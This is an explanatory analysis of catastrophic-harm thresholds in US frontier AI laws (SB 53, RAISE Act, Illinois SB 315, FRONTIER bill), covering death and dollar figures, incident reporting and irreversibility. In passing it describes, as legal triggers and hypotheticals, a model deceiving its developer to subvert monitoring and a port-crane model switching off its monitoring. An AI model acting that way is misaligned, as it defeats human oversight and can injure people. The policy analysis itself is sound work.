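# Catastrophic harm thresholds and irreversibility tests in AI law

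## How harm triggers work in law

A harm trigger is a legal condition, stated in terms of injury or damage, that brings a duty, a reporting requirement, a prohibition or liability into force when the facts meet it. American legislators have begun to write such triggers for artificial intelligence. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws define the harm they aim to prevent as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Environmental law often sets no figure and instead uses the test of whether damage would be serious or irreversible.

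The AI laws apply to few companies. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two figures. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but only the large ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

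### Condition and consequence

Every trigger has two parts, a condition and a consequence. A town ordinance might require police to close the lower bridge when the river passes four metres. The town council could change either part without changing the other. It could keep the four-metre mark but sound a siren instead, order an evacuation, or make the owner of an upstream dam pay for the damage downstream.

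AI bills show the same separation. California's first attempt was SB 1047, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill centered on "critical harm", which meant, broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It required developers to adopt a written safety protocol aimed at that harm before training a model, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it, and gave them 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably raised the risk. The drafters set a much lower condition for the heaviest penalties. A violation that caused a single death, or any bodily harm or harm to property, could bring a civil penalty of up to 10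 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

New York began in much the same way. The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. It tied a safety protocol, a ban on deployment and a 72-hour report to that definition. Legislators later repealed that text. The amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the 72-hour report and requires a published safety framework, but its transparency rules no longer forbid the release of a dangerous model. A large frontier developer still may not operate a model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state, but this prohibition doesn't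 depend on harm. The final act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, was nearly the same as in New York's first version, but the bill used it to limit developers' liability. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, so long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol. Whether a threshold is strict or lenient therefore depends on the legal consequence attached to it. Lowering New York's figure from 100 people to 50 would have given developers more harms to guard against, while the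 same change in SB 3444 would have left them liable for fewer.

Illinois later enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July 2026. The version passed by the Illinois Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California and adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law contains the audit and that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

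Under SB 53, a company must publish a safety framework if its model and revenue are large enough, even if it is sure that its models could hurt no one. The definition of catastrophic risk controls what the framework contains. The company must describe how it will judge whether a model could pose such a risk and how it will apply safeguards in response, and it must then comply with its own framework. The statutory harm therefore triggers safeguards only indirectly, through a rule the company has written for itself. The link is direct for incident reports, because the reporting deadline starts to run once a critical safety incident is discovered.

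### Before the harm and after it

A risk trigger applies when harm is likely enough, so it can take effect before anyone is hurt. An event trigger applies only after something has happened. For example, the council in a river town could close its bridge when high water is forecast (a risk trigger) or wait until the water arrives (an event trigger).

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer for legislators, sorts AI policies by whether they prevent harm or respond to it. It classes licensing, tests before release and limits on what a model can do as preventive, and incident reports and orders to take down content as responsive. Liability for damage is partly both, because a court awards money after the injury, but the prospect of paying gives a company reason to prevent it.

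The two kinds of trigger require different proof. A risk trigger requires someone to predict harm and judge whether the risk is serious enough. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk and SB 1047 referred to an "unreasonable" one, but neither sets a percentage. The developer usually makes the first judgment from its own tests, and a regulator or court can question it only later. An event trigger requires proof of past facts, such as how many people were injured and whether the model materially contributed, which can also be hard to establish.

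Incident reporting duties are an example of an event trigger. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority such as the police.

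Some reportable events are near misses, which harm nobody but make later harm more likely. One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Under the first New York State Senate text, a developer had to report a theft that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. SB 53 still covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This deception is reportable because of the risk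 it reveals, even if nobody is injured.

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth more when harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, such as physical injury or interference in an election that has already taken place. Prevention also matters more when harm happens quickly. An attack on critical infrastructure may be over before any remedy can arrive, while a biased lending system causes harm slowly enough for someone to step in.

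Curl and Rozenshtein also consider the drawbacks of prevention. Legislators have to predict harms from a technology with many uses, and a rule based on a poor prediction will restrict much that is harmless. A responsive rule lets a society learn from what went wrong and adjust, although that is little comfort to the people hurt in the meantime. Developers pay for prevention at the outset and usually pass the cost to their customers, whereas a responsive system leaves the loss with victims unless they win compensation. Curl and Rozenshtein expect a workable system to need both preventive and responsive rules.

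If a harm cannot be undone, a law that is triggered only after the harm occurs can neither prevent nor reverse that harm. It can only limit the spread, punish those responsible, or help prevent the next one. Drafters concerned about irreversible harm therefore have a strong reason to prefer a risk trigger, or at least a near-miss trigger, and to accept the difficulty of predicting harm.

### Four properties of harm

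Arguments about catastrophe tend not to distinguish four properties of harm. Size is the amount of harm, in lives, injuries or money. Probability is the chance that the harm will occur. A harm is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or one that works equally well, within a stated time and cost. It is non-compensable if no payment can make up for it, either because nothing can replace what was lost or because no one is able to pay or to receive payment.

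The size of a loss in dollars doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. Suppose a kitchen fire destroys $60,000 worth of cabinets and appliances, along with family photographs that have no market value. The insurer pays for a new kitchen that works as well as the old one, but nobody can bring back the photographs.

A harm can be unlikely but ruinous, like a house burning down, or likely but minor, like a dented bumper. People often combine size and probability by multiplying them into an expected loss. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $10 million both have an expected loss of $10 million, and for many purposes that makes them equal. Expected loss doesn't account for whether either loss could be repaired.

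The probability of a harm is also independent of whether it can be reversed. Delays on a bad railway line happen most weeks, but their effects usually pass within hours. A champagne cork rarely hits anyone in the eye, but it can permanently blind that eye. A high probability does not make a harm hard to compensate either. A removal firm chips plates on almost every job and pays for them, but money cannot replace the urn of ashes it loses once in twenty years.

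The size of a financial loss does not determine whether money can fully compensate for the harm. A builder who finishes a shopping centre six months late may owe the owner $20 million, and paying that sum makes up for the delay. But if an airline cancels a $300 flight and the passenger misses a funeral, even a refund of ten times the fare does not make up for missing it.

Irreversibility and non-compensability are the hardest pair to distinguish, because death, the most familiar example, is both. If roadworks close a street and a café loses its August trade, the loss is irreversible because the month cannot be repeated, but a payment for the missing profit leaves the owner no worse off. If an uninsured driver with no savings knocks down a garden wall, the harm is reversible because a bricklayer can rebuild the wall in two days, but the driver cannot pay and the householder bears the cost.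 This problem grows with scale. If the damage exceeds everything the responsible company owns, part of it will go unpaid even where money could have replaced every item.

These distinctions affect which legal consequence suits a trigger. Liability works well for large but compensable harm, since payment can restore the victim and the threat of having to pay can restrain the company. It works badly when payment cannot make up for the loss. Trial and error is a reasonable way to make rules for reversible harm but a poor way to make them for irreversible harm.

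The state laws expressly address the size of a harm, through counts of people and dollars, and its probability, through the words "foreseeable and material". Their definition of catastrophic risk has no separate test for irreversibility or non-compensability. It covers some harm of both kinds because it includes deaths, but property damage alone can also meet it, and much property damage can be repaired or compensated. The definition treats 51 deaths and the loss of $1.1 billion in insured, replaceable goods alike.

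### The two kinds of test

A number threshold is based on the amount of harm, measured in deaths, injuries or dollars, while an irreversibility trigger covers harm of any size that cannot be undone. The irreversibility trigger is drawn from the precautionary principle in environmental law. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

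A legislature writing AI law could use both numerical thresholds and an irreversibility test. It could let a risk of irreversible harm trigger duties by itself, even where the death toll and financial cost fall below the thresholds. It could instead keep the existing triggers and have developers or regulators consider irreversibility when they judge how severe a harm would be. Or it could decide that deaths and financial losses already capture most of what matters, and that another test would create more dispute than protection.

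## The death-toll and dollar thresholds, clause by clause

The state AI laws are best known for the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the rest of the definition, which is about 200 words long, determines which harms those figures apply to. An accident could kill 500 people without legally counting as a catastrophe. Anyone applying these laws needs the statutory text, because summaries tend to give only the figures.

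### Six versions of the threshold

California wrote the earliest version. The California Legislature passed the final text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the full text as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

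New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the starting date in both states, so SB 53 is the only version in force in December 2026.

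The federal version is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The table sets the six versions side by side. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Size of harm | How the harm must arise | Main duties |
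|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | CBRN weapon (mass casualties only); cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model under limited human oversight; or another grave harm of comparable severity | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, 72-hour reports, no release at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (New York) | Signed December 2025, since replaced | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | One of two listed routes, including a CBRN weapon | Safety protocol, 72-hour reports, no release at unreasonable risk |
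| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading control | Published framework, risk summaries, 15-day reports |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Signed March 2026, starts January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, with 72-hour reports and a disclosure statement |
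| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026, starts January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | As New York, with a yearly audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | As SB 53, but covers any weapons help that is not publicly available, and adds cyber weapons | As Illinois, with outside assessments of the largest developers at least every six months |

SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, so a court would have had to decide how many casualties were enough. Its dollar threshold would have risen with inflation each year, whereas the $1 billion in SB 53 is fixed. SB 1047 also had a residual clause for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. The clause did not mention permanence, but California's attorney general could have argued under it that a harm with few deaths and little measurable damage was as grave as mass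 casualties, perhaps because nobody could undo it. SB 53 has no similar clause. SB 1047's clause would also have created uncertainty, since a developer would have had to guess which harms a judge might think comparable.

New York's June 2025 text replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number of people. According to the New York State Senate text, it also counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had made it by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, and the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The 2026 amendments lowered the number of people and dropped the distillation rule, so the law no longer reaches as far down the supply chain.

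### SB 53's definition, part by part

New York and Illinois copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, so a reader who understands its definition of catastrophic risk understands all three. In outline, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm of a stated size, in an incident where the model does one of three listed things, unless an exclusion applies.

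**The risk.** SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. Suppose a company's tests show that its model can correct one difficult step in making a nerve agent but gets two other steps wrong. Two safety teams might disagree about whether these results show a material risk.

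The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the definition lacked clear, objective thresholds and left room for subjective readings by whistleblowers or regulators. Its letter appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, written for the Assembly floor, of the bill as amended on September 2. The group was right that "material" is open-ended, but replacing the word with a percentage would require someone to measure the chance of an event that has never happened, and nobody has a dependable way to do that.

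The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. An unreleased model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, for example if engineers use it to run the developer's computer systems. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called this frequency unnecessary and warned that hackers might target the summaries. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a later floor analysis of the September 5 text, reprints their letter.

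**Contribution.** Under SB 53, the model has to "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the sole or main cause, and the law sets no minimum share. If a group already has a trained chemist, a rented laboratory and most of the ingredients, and uses a model to solve the last problem in its recipe, the model's contribution could still be material even though people did nearly all the work.

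A single incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in total, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 41 others is large enough. Property includes intangible property, which could cover things like data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. If hackers wreck a company's servers and its stock then drops by $3 billion, only the damage to the servers and other property goes into the total.

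**The listed conduct.** The incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things.

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons item covers a model that helps a human, while the item on cyberattacks and crimes covers a model that acts more or less alone. Neither item covers a human gang that uses a frontier model to write better attack software but directs the attack itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, the draft bill at that time covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September,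 the bill no longer included the word "assist". The FRONTIER bill would close much of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons item.

Even the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, may have had the older wording in mind. At a hearing on September 11, he listed among his concerns models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The definition then before the committee would not have covered a model that merely made such an attack easier for human hackers.

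The range of crimes covered also widened and then narrowed. In June 2024, SB 1047 covered any serious or violent felony that a model committed autonomously, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final SB 1047 covered any crime in California's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence and resulted in death, great bodily injury or harm to property. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered extortion, theft and any serious or violent felony. The enacted law lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft. It omits arson, which is a serious felony in California, so if a model deliberately burned down an empty $2 billion factory, the fire would have to qualify in some other way, such as through the model having hacked the factory's controls.

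Evading control is the broadest item, because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. Suppose a model that operates the cranes at a port switches off its monitoring against its user's instructions, and a stack of containers then collapses and seriously injures 60 dock workers. The incident could qualify even if the collapse was an accident, because the model had evaded its user's control. SB 53 does not define "evading", though, so a developer could argue that a model that ignores an instruction by mistake has not evaded control.

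**The exclusions.** Three kinds of risk do not count. One is risk from information that a model provides but that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion covers a synthesis route that also appears in a chemistry textbook, but not one whose only other source is a rival company's chatbot. SB 1047 was more lenient because it excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from any source other than a model covered by the bill, and a smaller chatbot would have been such a source.

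SB 53 also excludes risk from lawful federal government activity, so a military cyber operation using a frontier model would fall outside the definition even if it destroyed $5 billion of property. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

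### Why the number alone is not enough

The harm must be large enough and must also come from an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The need for both is easy to miss because the definition so often uses "or", to separate deaths from injuries, harm to people from dollar losses, and each kind of listed conduct from the others.

If a city lets a frontier model set the chlorine dose at its water plant with nobody checking, and the model makes an arithmetic error that seriously injures 300 people, the toll is six times SB 53's number. The risk of such an accident is still not a catastrophic risk under the statute, because the model doesn't help anyone build a weapon or evade anyone's control, and an honest arithmetic error would not be murder or assault if a human made it. Conversely, if a model gives expert help to a poisoner whose homemade nerve agent could harm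 20 people at most, the conduct is on the statute's list but the harm is too small.

Summaries often leave out the conduct that the definition requires. Johnson, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a short guide to the bill for the news site CalMatters, described the definition as covering any case in which 50 or more people are killed or hurt, or property losses exceed $1 billion. A reader would conclude that any AI accident of that size counts. The guide also dropped the word "serious" before "injury" and started the count at 50 instead of 51. The synopsis in the committee's analysis for the September 11 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It omits both the conduct and serious injuries, although the analysis gives the full definition on the next page.

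Wiener was more careful at the hearing, where he said that cases of chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves were catastrophic for the family and "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A single suicide would fall far short of the bill's death threshold. It probably wouldn't meet the conduct requirement either, unless a prosecutor could show that the model had evaded control or had done something equivalent to murder without human oversight.

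### Critical safety incidents

A developer's duty to report depends on the separate definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event. Only one of them requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The table compares the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the enacted law and the FRONTIER bill.

| Event | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
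| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
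| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |

The enacted version of SB 53 is narrower than the July draft for every event except the harm from a catastrophic risk itself. New York's amended act and the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed use the same conditions as the enacted version.

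A developer must report a theft or loss of control that injures even one person, and the injury does not have to be serious. If a model escapes its developer's control while directing a warehouse robot, and the robot breaks a worker's wrist, the developer must report the event. If the robot destroys $200 million of stock but injures nobody, the developer does not have to report it as a loss of control. The July draft would have covered both cases.

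Because of the injury condition, California's 15-day deadline for reporting a theft of weights cannot start until somebody is hurt. If thieves copied a model in March and used it in November to disable a hospital's equipment, injuring two patients, the developer could have known about the theft for months without having to tell the state. By then the thieves could have made any number of copies, and reporting the theft would not recover them. Under the FRONTIER bill, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

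A version of the weaker condition survives in SB 53's whistleblower chapter. The chapter's own definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of weights that results only in property damage, and it applies to all foundation models, not just frontier ones. The definition is used to identify which employees are protected, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not create a duty to report.

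### The duties that depend on the definition

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk affects developers' safety frameworks, public statements and whistleblower protections, as well as the reporting of disasters. Large developers must describe in their frameworks their safeguards, their use of outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. No frontier developer of any size may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Employees who work on safety are protected from retaliation for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" to the attorney general, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk or the company has broken the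 law's other rules.

A narrow definition therefore has effects before an accident as well as after one. A company worried about a model's errors in water treatment can study them and publish the results, but it can also leave them out of its framework, its release summaries and its reports to the state. An employee who raises the alarm about them gets no protection under the catastrophic-risk provision.

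The July draft would have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted law has no such requirement, so a company can release a risky model without publicly defending the decision, as long as it follows its own framework and publishes the required summaries.

The penalties are modest. Under California's penalty section, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so. The New York State Legislature text also limits its reporting penalties to large developers, though it allows up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The FRONTIER bill would apply its $1 million maximum to all frontier developers and count each day of a continuing violation separately.

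The FRONTIER bill also attaches a new consequence to the familiar definition. It applies to "very large" developers, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of each. This is close to comparing expected benefits with expected losses. Two risks with the same probability and magnitude get equal weight, even if one loss would last six months and the other forever. An assessor might treat permanence as part of magnitude, but the definition doesn't require it.

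### From 100 people to 50

The legislative record shows when the number of people in SB 53's threshold changed but not why. The committee's July 16 analysis gives the number as more than 100. The floor analysis of the September 2 text gives it as 50, without explaining the change. The floor analysis of the September 5 text lists 13 recent amendments, including the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it does not list the lower threshold. Wiener did not mention it either when he went through the main changes at the September 11 hearing.

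The negotiations took place largely out of public view. Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the floor amendments with interested groups and the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, gave the same account. The committee's September analysis listed amendments that had narrowed the bill, and it may have omitted the lower death threshold because that change made the bill broader. These documents contain no evidence that the lower figure was a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the narrower list of conduct. The drafters may have thought that 100 was too high.

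New York almost certainly lowered its threshold from 100 to 50 because it adopted California's definition as a whole. Hochul complained in a memorandum that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators accepted the California text. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that kept several of his own provisions, but not the threshold of 100.

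Illinois then enacted the same wording in *Public Act 104-0538*, and Obernolte's federal bill repeats the numbers. The agreement among the four texts is evidence of copying, not of expert consensus on 50, and the California analyses behind the original wording give no reason for choosing that number.

### The California Report and irreversible harm

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harm.

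SB 53 draws on this work. Its opening findings cite the report and name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, three dangers the report had also singled out. The definition's list of conduct matches these dangers fairly closely, covering autonomous cyberattacks, weapons and evading control. Legislators expressed severity in numbers of people and dollars, but they had no equivalent for irreversibility, and the word does not appear in the definition.

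Both the July committee analysis and the September 2 floor analysis also quote the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The quoted passage warns that waiting for stronger evidence of a risk could leave society unprepared or even "make mitigation impossible". The legislature used this argument for acting early to justify having a law at all, but not to decide which harms the law should cover.

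California's review process is unlikely to correct this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not those of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". The California Report had advised legislators to build in ways of adapting thresholds over time, including by replacing the metric itself, but SB 53 applies this advice only to which models and companies the law covers. The FRONTIER bill is even more restrictive. It would let a federal official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would shrink the law's coverage, but the official could not change the definition of harm.

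From January 2028, the New York office that administers the RAISE Act must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends, which may change any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly text gives the state's emergency management agency a similar task from 2029. Neither agency can change the definition by itself, but either could propose an irreversibility trigger to its legislature as part of its ordinary work, while in California a legislator would have to propose one.

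## Checking what the numbers count

California's legislative record contains no explanation for the choice of 50 people and $1 billion, but readers can still test the figures, mostly with arithmetic. They can work out how much weight the threshold gives to people relative to property, how large a disaster it describes, and which losses are left out of the total.

### The implied value of a person

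Dividing the dollar figure by the number of people gives an implied value per person. New York's first RAISE Act and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 both pair 100 people with $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. The enacted SB 53 lowers the number of people to 50 but keeps the $1 billion, which doubles the implied value to $20 million, whether or not legislators meant to change it.

The obvious comparison is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Economists derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people use a dangerous road junction, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying there this year. If each would pay $142 to remove that risk, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average,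 one death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses the same figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date.

At that value, $1 billion of damage is equivalent to about 70 deaths. The earlier texts set the threshold at 100 deaths, or $1.42 billion by the department's measure, so they required a greater loss in lives than in property, which is hard to defend. The enacted version sets it at 50 deaths, or $710 million, which gives lives more weight than the department does. This is easier to justify, because insurance can't replace people who die as it can replace property.

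The same calculation can also convert dollars into a number of people. SB 1047 listed $500 million in damage alongside an undefined number of "mass casualties". A judge who wanted the two thresholds to match could have divided $500 million by the department's 2024 value of $13.7 million per life to get about 36 people.

The fit is much worse for injuries, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death. If we assume, for illustration, that a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would represent a loss of about $72 million. It would still meet the threshold, while a fire that destroyed $900 million of property would not. Drafters could count each injury as a fraction of a death, but they would need a severity scale, and lawyers would argue over where each injury belonged on it.

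The two thresholds are also alternatives, so a court cannot combine deaths and property damage to reach one. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither, although by the department's measure it costs almost $1.5 billion, about twice the cost of 51 deaths.

### The threshold on a national scale

Another check is whether the numbers amount to a catastrophe. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) lists the most serious risks to the country and scores the impact of each from 1 to 5. The table gives its bands for deaths, casualties and cost. The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.

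| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses the same bands. The government published a new edition in July 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives figures for the new edition's "moderate" level that match the older ones.

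Fifty deaths fall near the bottom of level 3, which the British government calls moderate, and so would the 100 deaths in the earlier American texts. A billion dollars is near the top of level 3, because it is worth less than £1 billion. Fifty-one serious injuries without a death reach only level 2. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so bands scaled to its population would also put 50 deaths at level 2.

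The match on cost is rough because British officials count economic damage of all kinds, including lost working hours, while SB 53 counts only property damage. An incident that destroyed $1 billion of property would usually disrupt business too, so its full cost could easily reach level 4.

The numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk" are lower than the name suggests. When the draft of SB 53 still set the threshold at 100 people, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that this high threshold captured "only the most dire situations". British planners would give their top score only to an event that killed at least ten times that many people. The committee's description is fairer if it also takes in the bill's list of qualifying conduct, which excludes most accidents of any size.

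A low death threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. The register helps officials plan for emergencies, whereas SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, and a legislature can reasonably ask for a plan to prevent 51 deaths. But the statute is weak in having only one level. It treats a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 60,000 as equally catastrophic and imposes the same duties for both. SB 53 allows developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" when they assess what their models can do, but it doesn't require them to distinguish a bad accident from a national disaster.

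### Ten years of inflation

If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today. A cyberattack that destroys $750 million of equipment at today's prices would fall well short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold in 2026 but exceed it in 2036. To keep pace with prices, the threshold would have to rise to about $1.34 billion by then.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) tied its $500 million figure to the state's consumer price index from January 2026, so with 3 percent inflation it would have reached about $672 million after ten adjustments. SB 53's figure is fixed, so inflation will make it easier to meet each year without a vote. That makes the law slightly stricter, but in a liability shield like Illinois's SB 3444, the same effect would widen the protection.

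A count of people does not lose value in this way, so the relative value of the two thresholds will change. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) put the value of a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since raised it by an average of about 3.5 percent a year to account for changes in prices and real incomes. At that pace it will reach $20 million around 2035. Fifty deaths and $1 billion will then be almost equal in value, by coincidence, and after that the dollar threshold will represent fewer than 50 deaths.

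### One incident or many

SB 53 counts only harm "arising from a single incident". The July 2025 draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law omits schemes and courses of conduct. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) quotes Senator Wiener calling the July version "a working draft".

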